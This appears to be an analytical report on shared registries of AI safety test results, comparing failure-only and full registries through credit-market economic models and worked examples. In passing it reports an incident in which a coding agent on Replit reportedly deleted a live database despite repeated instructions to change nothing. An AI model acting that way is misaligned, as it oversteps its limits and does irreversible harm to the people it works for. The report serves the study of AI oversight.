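# Shared registries of frontier-model safety test results and their effect on developer behaviour

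## What a safety-test registry records and who uses it

A shared registry of safety test results is a record, open to several parties, of how named AI models did in safety tests. This report focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a handful of companies build. Lenders have long kept shared records about borrowers, and similar records cover clinical trials, flights and sellers on online marketplaces. The idea is new in AI, and the existing examples are partial. It is still unclear whether such a registry changes what developers do, and whether listing passes as well as failures makes a difference.

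A *failure-only registry* lists only failed tests, incidents or defaults, so a reader can't tell whether a model with no entry passed every test or took none. A *full registry* also lists passes, which lets a reader distinguish tested models from untested ones.

A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter whether a registry records passes as well as failures. Suppose there are 100 models and one test for a dangerous ability. Developers run the test on 50 of the models, and one model in five would fail in both the tested and untested groups. A registry that records only failures then lists ten models. The other 90 look alike, although 40 passed and 50 were never tested, and a model picked at random from the 90 has about an 11% chance (10 in 90) of being one that would fail. If the registry also records passes, that chance falls to zero for the 40 that passed, on the optimistic assumption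 that the test never errs, and rises to 20% for the 50 untested models.

The failure-only registry makes careful developers look worse than they are and helps the others avoid scrutiny. A developer that has not yet tested its model can work out that running the test carries a one in five chance of a listed failure, while skipping it carries none.

Would real developers act on that sum? That is a question about evidence, and arithmetic cannot settle it.

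### Tests, passes and failures

A *safety evaluation*, or safety test, checks whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, or whether its safeguards hold. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) divides evaluations into four kinds (capability, safety, security and alignment) and uses "safety" more narrowly, for tests of unintended harm and misuse. The wider sense is more useful for registries, because whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a capability question that also matters for safety.

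A *pass* is a result on the safe side of a threshold that someone has set, and a *failure* is a result on the other side. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model fails by doing the task well. In one clear example of a pass, OpenAI reported that its internal safety group had judged that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

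Many results are not a clear pass or failure. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its later ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how the company defines High in that area, but it treated the model as High as a precaution. It is unclear how a registry should record such a result. Other results are rates, such as how often a model states falsehoods, and someone has to choose a cut-off before a registry can list them as passes or failures. Some passes also mean very little. OpenAI wrote that recent models do almost perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content and that the test no longer gives a useful signal.

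The *denominator* is the total number of tests, loans or flights among which the recorded failures occurred. A model that fails three of four tests is very different from one that fails three of four hundred, but a registry that records only failures shows them identically. A full registry supplies the denominator, but only if developers enter every test. If they practise *selective disclosure*, publishing favourable results and withholding unfavourable ones, the registry will understate the failure rate.

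### Subjects, contributors and users

Every such registry has three roles. The *subject* is the party whose performance the registry records, the *contributor* supplies the entries, and the *registry user* reads them to make a decision.

A credit registry holds records about borrowers, written by lenders rather than by the borrowers themselves. A lender enters a *negative record* when a borrower defaults, and some registries also accept a *positive record* when the borrower repays on time. Other lenders check these records when the same borrower applies for a loan. The lender writing an entry has just had its own money at stake, and it has a reason to take part because it wants to see what other lenders know.

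The subject of an AI registry is the developer, whose models' test results it records. The users could be business customers, insurers, regulators or rival developers. It is less clear who the contributor is.

Outside evaluators could contribute results to a registry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes their work as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's filing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI developers describe their own practices, named the American and British government AI safety institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo, among those it had worked with. Rival developers can contribute too. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI noted that both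 companies had relaxed some external safeguards to make the testing possible.

Very often, developers contribute the results themselves. Even when an outsider does the testing, the developer may decide what the public reads, which makes the record less trustworthy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that findings from testing before release fall under a non-disclosure agreement or need its approval, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at launch.

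### Two ways a registry can lower the failure rate

Suppose a bank lends to a hundred people in a town and ten default. The bank then joins a credit registry, and the next year only five customers default. Why did defaults fall?

Perhaps the registry showed that five of the ten had defaulted elsewhere, and the bank turned those five away. It now has five defaults on 95 loans, or 5.3%, although no one has paid a bill they would otherwise have skipped. This is a *selection effect*, in which results improve only because users choose better subjects.

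Or perhaps the bank lent to all hundred again, and five of the ten put off buying a car and paid on time because they knew every other lender would see a missed payment. That leaves five defaults, a rate of 5%. This is a *conduct effect*, in which subjects take more care because their performance goes on record.

The two are almost impossible to tell apart from the bank's accounts, and both can happen at once. Separating them requires following the same borrowers before and after, or finding borrowers whom the lender could not have screened out.

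The distinction between selection and conduct matters more for AI than for banks. A bank avoids a loss by refusing a bad borrower, but a risky AI developer refused by one customer can still sell its model to others, and a dangerous model might hurt people who never bought it. Customers also have few frontier developers to choose from. The threat of losing customers might well make a developer take more care, but that would be an effect on conduct. So a fall in defaults after lenders start sharing records is, on its own, weak evidence of how AI developers would behave.

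### Records that already exist

The oldest shared records of AI safety cover only failures, and they mostly record incidents rather than test results. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best known. The AI Incident Database groups public reports of AI failures into incident records. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses clusters of news stories and covers hazards as well as incidents.

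The Agent Incident Registry covers AI agents, systems that act through software tools on authority delegated to them. Its compilers work at Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for such agents, and they declare this conflict of interest. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidate events, merged duplicates and ended up with 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Each record must have a source that the compilers could retrieve and a quotation from it. One record covers a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 after repeated instructions to change nothing.

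Someone suffered real harm in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. Because the records cover only failures, this percentage does not measure the risk of using an agent. It also depends on the mix of sources. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and of failures with no attacker involved, but in only 5 of the 285 from researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports. In the subset that Kumar and colleagues treat as primary (generative systems in which the agent itself acted), the share is 24%, and it rises to 40% if one drops the ten websites that supplied the most records.

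Those 285 records are close to being failed safety tests: in each case, somebody probed a product and found a way to break it. No one knows how many others probed a product and found that it held, since, as Kumar and colleagues put it, "controls that hold are seldom reported". They also point out that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in the catalogue, so a company can collect entries by being open about its flaws. Because the total number of tests is unknown, they rule out using the registry to estimate failure rates or rank vendors, two of the uses a customer or insurer would most want.

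*Evaluation Cards*, a public project of a research network called the EvalEval Coalition, collects published scores, good and bad, and shows what is missing. The principles stated on its site include "We do not impute" and "Gaps are data", so if a developer did not publish a score, the site shows an empty cell. It lists developers' own scores and outsiders' scores in separate rows and assigns no grades or pass marks.

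*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) applied the scheme to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks, most of them not about safety) and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. There were 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported on the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. On safety benchmarks, independent reporting was more common than reporting by developers, who were the only source for 0.8% of results, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks of agents.

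This only partly fixes the problem of the blanks. An empty cell in Evaluation Cards means that no one published a score, so a developer that never ran the test leaves the same gap as one that ran it, disliked the result and didn't publish it. To tell the two apart, someone would have to record each planned test before the developer ran it. The scheme has a field for this, a link to an advance registration of the evaluation, but Reuel and colleagues found it filled in for none of the 635 benchmarks.

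The third type of record is one that a developer publishes about itself. OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub on 14 May 2025. System cards give test results when a model comes out, but OpenAI said it would use the hub to "share metrics on an ongoing basis", CNBC reported. The page covered harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and how well a model follows its instructions. OpenAI called the contents a "snapshot" and a subset of its results. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* noted an obvious weakness, that OpenAI both runs the tests and chooses which results to show. OpenAI has since put its system cards on a separate site, *Deployment safety*, with entries that run up to its GPT-6 models.

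A smaller difficulty is that the version tested may also differ from the version released. CNBC reported that OpenAI had been criticised for not running certain safety evaluations on the final version of its o1 model. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, replied that OpenAI had tested near-final versions and that the later changes were too minor to need new tests. He may well have been right, but an entry that read "o1: passed" would not have shown that the tests were run on earlier versions. A useful registry therefore has to name the version tested as well as the model.

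| Record | What it lists | Who contributes | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Failures only: incidents involving AI systems | Its compilers, from public reports | Anyone |
| OECD incident monitor | Failures only: incidents and hazards | The OECD, from news stories | Anyone |
| Agent Incident Registry | Failures only: 487 events involving AI agents | Researchers at Anaconda, from public sources | Anyone |
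| Evaluation Cards | Published scores, good and bad, with gaps on display | Developers and outside evaluators | Anyone |
| OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub | A subset of OpenAI's own results | OpenAI | Anyone |
| Government registry (a proposal by McKernon and colleagues) | Results of whatever tests a developer has run | Developers, under a legal duty | Approved officials; the public can check only that a model has an entry |

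### The proposal for government registries

The last row of the table goes back to a short piece from July 2023, *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) proposed that developers describe their largest models to the government in confidence, and that it be unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered one. They proposed no other substantive requirements for the time being. Part of the appeal, for them, was that scrupulous companies would register and those that tried to avoid it would draw attention to themselves. In the terms used above, that is mostly a hope for selection, with the state as the user.

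Hadfield also co-wrote the much longer 2024 proposal. It would require developers to register each qualifying model before release and revisit the entry twice a year. Companies that failed to register would face fines proportional to their turnover, and businesses would have to check that the models they used were registered.

Drug regulators require safety tests, but McKernon and colleagues decided against requiring any particular evaluation for their registry, first because the science was not ready. Frontier models are so flexible that two people can get very different results from the same one, and no existing test could show that such a model was safe. Governments could still use narrow tests for known threats, but the public might then believe a model was safe because it had passed a test that wasn't sensitive enough to show that. McKernon and colleagues call this safety-washing. They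 also wanted to limit the burden on developers, so they favored a light registry that mostly gathered information developers already had. This was partly because mandatory standards suit mature industries and partly because they expected developers to fight anything heavier.

Under the proposal, a developer would have to disclose the kinds of evaluation it had already run, the methods, the scores, and any successful attempts to break its safeguards. Once better evaluations existed, those would become a condition of entry.

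That was a reasonable position in 2024, but it gives developers an incentive to test less, because they have to report only the tests that someone ran. A developer that tests a great deal therefore reports more of its own problems to the government than one that tests very little. Officials could at least see which kinds of test were missing, so for them alone the scheme works as a full registry.

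Everyone else, including customers, insurers and rivals, could learn only that a model had an entry. The proposal includes a logo that developers could display as proof of the entry. This seems like an odd addition given the proposal's concern about safety-washing, because a model could carry the logo without having undergone any safety tests.

There is a serious argument for the secrecy. Results of dangerous-capability tests can show a malicious reader which harmful tasks a model can help with and where its safeguards fail. McKernon and colleagues also feared that shared data would spur developers to race one another. Credit registries have no close equivalent of the misuse risk, because reading someone's loan history doesn't teach anyone how to default. A public registry might avoid that risk by listing verdicts without the methods, but readers would then have less to check.

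### Evidence from neighbouring fields

Nobody appears to have tested whether shared registries change what AI developers do. No known study compares developers with and without a registry, or developers under a registry that records only failures with those under one that records all results. Such a study would be hard to run because there are few developers to compare, and the existing records are new and cover different things.

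The remaining evidence is indirect. Economic models predict how a self-interested borrower or seller would behave under different kinds of record, but the predictions are only as reliable as their assumptions. Experimenters can change what a record shows and observe how people react, though the participants are not AI companies. Credit registries that started with defaults and later added repayments come closest to the change at issue, and they operate in real markets, but they cover many borrowers, each of them small. Clinical trial registries, flight data and marketplace ratings cover other kinds of subject, including some large firms with a lot to hide. What AI developers have chosen to publish so far is the only evidence about the right companies, but it shows how they behave when they have no obligations to a shared registry.

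## Economic models of how shared records affect effort

Padilla and Pagano (1999), in *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device*, showed that borrowers may try hardest to repay when lenders share only information about defaults. If lenders share more, borrowers may try no harder than they would with no registry. The extra information in the model is neither a repaid loan nor a passed test, so whether the result counts against listing passes in a safety registry depends on the details.

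### Two periods and two kinds of borrower

The model has two periods, two competing banks and a large crowd of entrepreneurs with no money of their own. In each period an entrepreneur borrows one unit to run a project. A share γ of them are able, and an able entrepreneur's project earns either R∗ or nothing. The others are unable, so their projects always fail and they always default. (They borrow anyway because, Padilla and Pagano assume, they enjoy being in business.)

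An able entrepreneur chooses p, the probability of success, through the effort they put in before borrowing, such as hiring a good manager or preparing a proper business plan. Banks can't write effort into a contract, and at first they can't tell able borrowers from unable ones. By the second period each bank has learned which of its own customers are able, but its rival knows only what the two banks have agreed to share about those customers.

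Over both periods, an able borrower's payoff is:

p[(R∗ − R₁) + (R∗ − E(R₂))] − V(p)

R₁ is what the borrower must repay on the first loan, including interest, and E(R₂) is what they expect to owe on the second. V(p) is the cost of effort, which climbs more and more steeply as p rises. The bracket is multiplied by p because a borrower whose project fails earns nothing and pays nothing. The bank writes off the debt, so a default can hurt the borrower only later, through the record.

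Suppose first that a default has no effect on the second loan. The marginal benefit of effort is then 2R∗ − R₁ − E(R₂), which is the whole bracket, and the borrower increases effort until its marginal cost equals that benefit.

Now let the banks share defaults. A borrower who repaid the first loan owes R_N on the second, and one who defaulted owes a larger amount, R_D. The expected amount is therefore

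E(R₂) = pR_N + (1 − p)R_D

and raising p makes the cheaper loan more likely. Each unit of p lowers E(R₂) by R_D − R_N. The borrower pays for the second loan only if the second project succeeds, which happens with probability p, so the saving is worth p(R_D − R_N). The gain from a little more effort is now:

2R∗ − R₁ − E(R₂) + p(R_D − R_N)

Padilla and Pagano call the last term the disciplinary effect. It is a pure conduct effect.

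R_D is larger than R_N because an outside bank has to charge for the risk that a defaulter is an unable borrower rather than an able one who had bad luck. Repayment removes that risk, since only able borrowers ever repay. The borrower's own bank knows which type the borrower is, but it has no reason to charge much less than its rival would.

If the banks share borrowers' types, meaning whether each one is able, the rival already knows which borrowers are able and learns nothing more from a default. R_D then equals R_N, the last term is zero, and an able borrower goes back to the old level of effort.

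For any given p, the rest of the formula is the same under all three arrangements. Banks that expect to profit later from private knowledge of their customers compete for them at the start, and give up that profit by charging a lower R₁. So sharing information changes when borrowers pay, but not the total they expect to pay.

### A worked case

In an example with 100 borrowers, 80 are able. Banks must get back an average of one unit for each unit they lend. A successful project earns 6, and V(p) is 7.5p², so the marginal disutility of effort is 15p. If p starts at 0.5, 40 able borrowers repay their first loan and 60 borrowers default, 40 of whom are able.

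If the banks share defaults, an outside bank knows that everyone who repaid is able. Half of them will repay again, so it breaks even by charging 2. Two thirds of the defaulters are able and half of those will repay, so the bank recovers one loan in three and has to charge 3.

| What the banks share | First loan | Second loan after repaying | Second loan after defaulting | Added gain from effort |
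|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Defaults | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Types | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An able borrower expects to owe 4.5 in total in every row. When banks share nothing, or share borrowers' types, the marginal return to effort is 12 − 4.5 = 7.5. This equals the marginal cost at an effort of 0.5 (15 × 0.5 = 7.5), so effort stays there. When banks share defaults, the marginal return rises to 8 while the marginal cost is still 7.5, so able borrowers work harder. Fewer of them default, banks charge less, and effort settles at about 0.58. The default rate among able borrowers falls from 50% to about 42%.

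That is an improvement, but p is still below its efficient level, which in this example would be 0.8 if banks knew everything and could see effort.

Each borrower's effort depends on what banks charge, which depends on how hard other borrowers work, so the same parameter values can produce several outcomes. In one, effort reaches about 0.96. So few able borrowers then default that a default strongly suggests low ability, and able borrowers work harder than is efficient to avoid one. Padilla and Pagano's ranking of the three arrangements compares the highest-effort outcome under each, though all three also have an outcome in which borrowers make no effort and banks do not lend. They suggest that when fear of default pushes effort too high, banks could in some cases restore the efficient level by also revealing the type of a random fraction of able borrowers.

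### What a passed test resembles

It would be a mistake to cite this result against a full registry, because the information that weakens effort in the model is about borrowers' characteristics, not their repayments. Padilla and Pagano call default data "black information" and contrast it with "white information", such as a borrower's line of business, total debt, job history and criminal record. Other economists use "white information" more broadly. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2018), in *Memory and Markets*, also include patterns of repayment, so a reader who relies on the label could easily mistake the result for a finding about positive records.

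The model also has no untested subjects, because everyone borrows in the first period. A bank that sees no default therefore knows that the borrower repaid, so sharing only defaults gives banks the same information as a full registry of loans, including the total number of loans.

Padilla and Pagano don't consider people who have never borrowed, but the worked case can be extended to include them. Suppose 100 newcomers, 80 of them able, look for their first loan in the second period, and the banks can't tell them from people who repaid. There are now 140 people with clean files, 40 repayers and 100 newcomers. Of these, 120 are able, so the break-even charge for a clean file is 2.33 rather than 2. The penalty for defaulting falls from 1 to 0.67, and the added gain from effort falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If the registry then starts to record repayments, the gain returns to 0.5.

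In this economic model, positive records increase effort when some subjects are untested. This applies to a registry that lists only failed safety tests.

A passed safety test is much like a repaid loan when the pass took effort and the developer's next model could fail without similar effort. For example, a developer might find that its model gives dangerous advice and spend two months strengthening the safeguards before the model passes. But a model can also pass a test of dangerous abilities because it isn't capable enough to do the task. OpenAI's judgement that o3 and o4-mini fell below its High threshold was based largely on how capable those models were, so it is weak evidence of how much care the company took.

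In Padilla and Pagano's model, borrowers make less effort when banks know so much about them that a default barely changes the banks' opinion. A registry could have the same effect on a developer if people who had seen it pass a test would not think worse of it after a later failure. One pass on an imperfect test is very unlikely to protect a developer that much, but a reputation as "the safe lab" might.

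### When sharing quality raises effort

Two years earlier, the same economists had reached the opposite conclusion about sharing information on borrower quality. Padilla and Pagano (1997), in *Endogenous Communication among Lenders and Entrepreneurial Incentives*, started with a bank that alone knows which of its customers are good. Other banks can't tell, so a good customer can't get a fair price elsewhere, and the bank can charge high rates later. Borrowers expect this and put in less effort because the bank will take part of the reward.

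If a bank commits to sharing what it knows about its borrowers, rivals can compete for the good ones. Interest rates on later loans then fall, so borrowers work harder because they expect to keep more of what they earn. The bank loses some future profit but gains now from better repayment, so it may share voluntarily.

The two models make different assumptions about competition. In the 1997 model, a bank knows more than its rivals from the start, so it profits from its customers throughout, and sharing reduces that profit. In the later model, the banks start out equally uninformed, and competition between them eliminates all such profit before the first loan.

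In the worked case, borrowers paid a discounted price of 2 on the first loan and 2.5 on the second when banks shared nothing. As a rough illustration, suppose weak competition had let banks charge 2.5 both times, for a total of 5. Sharing types would then have cut the total to 4.5 and raised the gain from effort by 0.5, as much as sharing defaults did under strong competition. The effect of sharing information about quality can therefore range from nothing to quite large, depending on one assumption about how banks compete.

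For this to apply to AI, someone would have to know privately that a developer is careful and be able to profit from keeping that secret. An insurer that has inspected a developer's safeguards might qualify, if no other insurer can see the results and the developer has to keep paying its price. The insurer's power over the developer seems fairly weak, because a developer with favourable results can publish them or pay for another inspection, while a borrower in the 1997 model cannot prove anything to a rival bank.

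Padilla and Pagano also noted in the later paper that a bank would be tempted to describe its able customers as unable, to keep rivals away from them. Defaults are easier to verify than a banker's opinion of someone's ability, which may be why lenders share them more readily. In the survey they cite, credit bureaus pooled black information in all 30 countries where they operated and white information in only 18. If AI companies entered results for their rivals' models in a registry, they would face the same temptation, so the registry would need entries that somebody else could check.

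### How long a record should last

Readers of a registry might ignore a developer's failed safety test if it follows fifty passes, but not if it follows only one. Vercammen (1995), in *Credit Bureau Policy and Sustainable Reputation Effects in Credit Markets*, argued that the benefits of reputation fade as credit histories lengthen, because lenders gradually learn what each borrower is like. He proposed limiting how much of the history lenders can see.

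As a hypothetical example, suppose good borrowers repay 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, and a lender initially considers both types equally likely. After one repayment, the lender puts the chance that the borrower is good at 60%, and a default on the next loan would cut it to 27%. After ten repayments, the estimate is 98% and a default would cut it only to about 94%, so the borrower has very little reputation at stake. If the lender could see only the latest two loans, the same default would cut the estimate from 69% to 27%.

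The drawback of hiding old records is that lenders know less about their borrowers. The theory is also not fully settled. Padilla and Pagano point out that Diamond, in a related model from 1989, found that incentives gradually strengthen. Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*, observe that Vercammen's conclusions rest on an approximate solution to a numerical example with some strong simplifications.

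Elul and Gottardi asked when a registry should erase defaults and keep successes. American credit bureaus do something close to this. They must drop a bankruptcy after ten years but can report a good account indefinitely. As of January 2007, over 90% of the 113 countries with credit bureaus put some time limit on adverse information.

In the model, safe borrowers always repay. Risky borrowers repay with probability π_h if they make an effort, which costs them c, and with the lower probability π_l if they don't. A loan to a risky borrower is worth making only if the borrower makes the effort. Because only risky borrowers fail, a recorded failure identifies a borrower as risky, and no lender will finance that borrower again.

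The bureau erases each failure with probability q, as if the loan had never happened. Risky borrowers then make the effort if

c/(π_h − π_l) ≤ (Y − r) + β(v⁺ − qv)

The left side is the cost of effort relative to how much effort improves the odds of success. On the right, Y − r is what the borrower keeps from a successful project after repaying r, and β is the weight the borrower puts on the future. The value of continuing with one more success on file is v⁺, and the value of continuing with the file unchanged is v. Continuing with a recorded failure is worth nothing, so after a failure v counts only in the fraction q of cases where the bureau forgets it.

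A higher q directly lowers the right side, so forgetting makes failure less damaging to the borrower and weakens effort beforehand. Forgetting a failure strengthens effort afterwards, because a borrower with a clean file is again grouped with the safe ones, pays a lower rate and has a reputation to lose.

Which effect is larger depends mostly on how burdensome effort is. When the burden is light, some forgetting raises total welfare. When it is very heavy, risky borrowers make no effort whatever the bureau does, each extra loan to them destroys value, and the bureau should never forget. In between, forgetting can raise welfare if there are enough safe borrowers. Erasing every default is best only in rather extreme cases. Forgetting never helps if effort guarantees success, because a default could then only result from a lack of effort. Erasing successes never helps either, because it weakens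 incentives without giving anyone a fresh start.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo arrived at nearly the opposite policy, in which the registry deletes positive records early and negative ones late. In their market, each seller's quality shifts between good and bad on its own. Buyers learn the quality after a purchase and leave feedback. The average seller isn't worth buying from, so without information there is no trade.

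If the registry in this market keeps all records permanently, trade gradually stops. Every good seller eventually turns bad, makes a sale and gets a negative record. The seller may become good again, but buyers never find out. Their estimate of the seller's quality rises back towards the average but never exceeds it, and because the average is too low, nobody buys from that seller again.

Trade can survive if buyers are willing to try sellers with no record, which means that the sellers with no record have to be good enough on average. Long negative records help by keeping bad sellers out of that group. Long positive records hurt, because they take good sellers out of it. In the simplest case, where quality hardly changes at all, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's condition for trade is:

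(1 + mT⁻)e^(−mT⁺) ≥ (1 − μ)/(μ(θ − 1))

Here T⁻ and T⁺ are how long the registry keeps negative and positive records, m is how often a seller has something to sell, μ is the share of good sellers, and θ is what a good product is worth to a buyer. The seller values any product at 1, and a bad one is worthless to the buyer.

Suppose 30% of sellers are good, a good product is worth 2, and each seller has something to sell once a year on average. If the registry keeps no positive records, it has to keep negative ones for 16 months. This keeps bad sellers out of the market long enough that half of the sellers without a record are good, which makes an unknown seller's product worth 1. If the registry keeps positive records for one year, it has to keep negative ones for more than five years. If it keeps positive records for two years, it has to keep negative ones for about 16 years.

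Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo argue that a registry should delete negative records after a while, because an old one may describe a seller who has since improved. The only way to find out is for somebody to buy, and individual buyers won't take that risk for everyone else's benefit. The version they published in 2024 keeps the main conclusion, that registries should delete negative records sufficiently late and positive ones sufficiently early.

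These two pieces of advice conflict, and Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo note that the policy Elul and Gottardi favour would lead to a breakdown in their market. But the two models address different questions. Elul and Gottardi's risky borrowers choose whether to make an effort, and those with a good record have a reason to protect it. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market, nothing a seller does affects quality, and sellers care only about today's sale. Buyers use records to choose which sellers to try, so any benefit comes from selection. The breakdown also depends on average seller quality being low. If the average seller is worth buying from, sellers with old negative records gradually return to the market, and trade continues even with permanent records. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model therefore gives no reason to delete passes from a registry meant to make developers more careful.

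The length of a record's memory can also affect whether its readers act on it. *The Design of Credit Information Systems* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2017) studies a market where lenders need to exclude defaulters temporarily to give borrowers a reason to repay. A borrower near the end of the exclusion period is a good prospect, so individual lenders are tempted to lend to that borrower early, and the punishment fails. When lenders have perfect information about a borrower's recent history but see nothing earlier, no lending survives. A vaguer record that groups recent defaulters with those who defaulted longer ago works better, because lenders can no longer identify the good prospects. A big customer that stops buying from an AI developer after a failed test might be similarly tempted to return early when the next impressive model comes out.

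The right length of time to keep records probably varies. Blattner, Hartwig and Nelson (2022), in *Information Design in Consumer Credit Markets*, fitted a model to American credit files and found that the best length depends on how much more borrowers know about their own risk than lenders do, and on how long that risk lasts. They estimated that American credit reporting recovers about two thirds of the welfare that would be lost without it. Shorter histories would drive some borrowing out of the market but help people who can't get credit because they have no history. Borrowers in the model don't choose whether to default, so these estimates mostly leave out the effort that Padilla and Pagano set out to explain.

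### Conditions for applying the models to AI developers

The borrowers in Padilla and Pagano's model are numerous and small, whereas frontier developers are few and large, which probably weakens the disciplinary effect. That effect depends on the gap between R_D and R_N, which for a developer corresponds to how much worse its contracts, insurance or access to customers become after a failure. With so few suppliers, customers may keep buying from a developer that fails a test. People also already know a good deal about each company from the press and former staff. This knowledge works somewhat like sharing borrowers' types in the model, so one more failed test may not change many minds. A developer can also avoid a bad entry by not running the test, which borrowers in the model cannot do.

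Developers keep replacing their models, so it also matters whether a registry files results by model or by developer. If it files them by model, each new version starts with no record, and last year's failure does the developer very little harm this year. In the formula, R_D moves towards R_N and the added gain from effort shrinks. Filing by developer as well as by version would keep R_D and R_N apart, but it would also let companies build up the long good histories that worried Vercammen. Showing readers only the last few versions might be a sensible compromise if a developer's carefulness is fairly stable. If it changes a lot with each new generation of staff and training methods, readers should discount old passes anyway.

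Elul and Gottardi's case for forgetting failures applies only if one failure can shut someone out of the market and failures sometimes come from bad luck. It seems plausible that bad luck causes some safety test failures. But one failure doesn't shut out the biggest AI companies, which can fix the model and carry on. It could shut out a small new lab trying to win its first large customers.

In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market, quality changes by itself, which describes successive model versions fairly well if nobody can predict how the next one will turn out. The rest of their set-up fits badly because customers already buy frontier models with hardly any shared safety records, so the market can exist without a registry, and there is no large pool of anonymous developers for buyers to try. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's warning about positive records might apply better to a market with thousands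 of small firms selling AI agents.

In all of these models, people react to the record because they lose money when its subject fails. A bank that ignores a borrower's history of defaults loses money on bad loans. The buyer of a dangerous AI model may lose nothing when the model causes harm, in which case it has little reason to penalize the developer for a failed test. The disciplinary effect would then have to come from registry users who bear some of the losses, such as insurers that cover the harm, or from regulators with the power to impose penalties.

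## Economic models of testing and disclosure

Developers can often choose not to test, whereas borrowers can't avoid producing a repayment record. The effort models leave this choice out. In models that include it, a registry can change how much developers test as well as how hard they work to pass, and a badly designed registry could reduce testing.

### What a developer gains by testing

Suppose there are 1,000 models, 300 of them hazardous, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A test catches 60% of the hazardous models and never fails a safe one. Developers test a random half of the models. The 500 tested models include 150 hazardous ones, of which the test catches 90 and misses 60, so 410 models pass. The 500 untested models include the other 150 hazardous ones.

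A failure-only registry lists the 90 models that failed. Of the 910 models without an entry, 210 are hazardous (60 that the test missed and 150 that were not tested), so a model without an entry has a 23% chance of being hazardous. A full registry also separates the 410 models that passed, of which 60 (14.6%) are hazardous, from the 500 untested models, of which 150 (30%) are hazardous.

Now let a developer's reward be 1 minus the hazard that readers perceive. A recorded failure earns 0, because the test raises no false alarms and a failed model is certainly hazardous. A developer that runs the test has an 18% chance of failing (30% × 60%) and an 82% chance of passing. Under the failure-only registry its expected reward is:

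- If it tests: 0.82 × (1 − 0.23) + 0.18 × 0 = 0.63
- If it doesn't test: 1 − 0.23 = 0.77

Testing loses the developer 0.14 before it has paid for the test, because a pass leaves its record as blank as before.

A developer gets a higher reward by not testing, whatever the others do. If all the others tested, a blank record would imply a 14.6% hazard, and the remaining developer would get 0.70 by testing and 0.85 by not testing. If none of the others tested, it would get 0.57 by testing and 0.70 by not testing. Developers that care only about this reward will therefore never test, so the registry ends up empty and readers return to estimating a 30% hazard.

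Under the full registry, the expected reward is:

- If it tests: 0.82 × (1 − 0.146) + 0.18 × 0 = 0.70
- If it doesn't test: 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

Under the full registry, the developer's expected reward is the same with or without testing. A test raises the perceived hazard of some models and lowers it for others, but if readers interpret results correctly, the average stays at 30%. If the reward falls linearly as perceived hazard rises, the expected gain from a pass equals the expected loss from a failure. The full registry therefore removes the penalty for testing but creates no incentive to test, so even a small fee or a week's delay would deter the developer.

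Real customers often make a yes-or-no decision, which changes the result. Suppose they buy only if they estimate the hazard to be below 20%. Under the full registry, they estimate it at 30% for an untested model and 14.6% for one that passed, so they buy only the model that passed. Testing now gives the developer an 82% chance of sales it could not otherwise make. Under the failure-only registry, they estimate the hazard at 23% for every model without an entry, so they buy none of them, including the 410 that passed.

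If developers tested more than about 69% of models, a blank record would fall below 20% and customers would start buying. But each developer could then make the sale for certain by not testing, against an 82% chance if it tested, so that much testing would probably not last. (With only a handful of developers, one of them might keep testing because its own choice noticeably moves the average.)

The incentive depends heavily on where customers set the limit. If they accept anything below 35%, untested models already sell, so testing only exposes a developer to an 18% risk of losing its customers. If they insist on less than 10%, they refuse even a model that has passed this test. The full registry rewards testing only when the limit is between 14.6% and 30%, because customers then refuse an untested model but accept one that has passed.

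Frontier models already sell without such a registry, so many customers are probably closer to the 35% case. A full registry would only give developers a strong reason to test if someone with influence over sales started refusing untested models.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Developers with good results might publish them anyway, which would make it unnecessary for a registry to list passes. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the classic argument for this. A seller offers a closed box containing between zero and 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller keeps quiet, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by mentioning them.

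The same reasoning applies to vague claims. A seller who promises "at least six apples" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Buyers therefore assume the worst consistent with the seller's claim, and the seller does best by revealing the exact number. More generally, if two sellers with goods of different quality made the same claim, buyers would offer a price between what the two goods are worth, and the seller with the better good would gain by revealing its quality. This reasoning holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never buy again.

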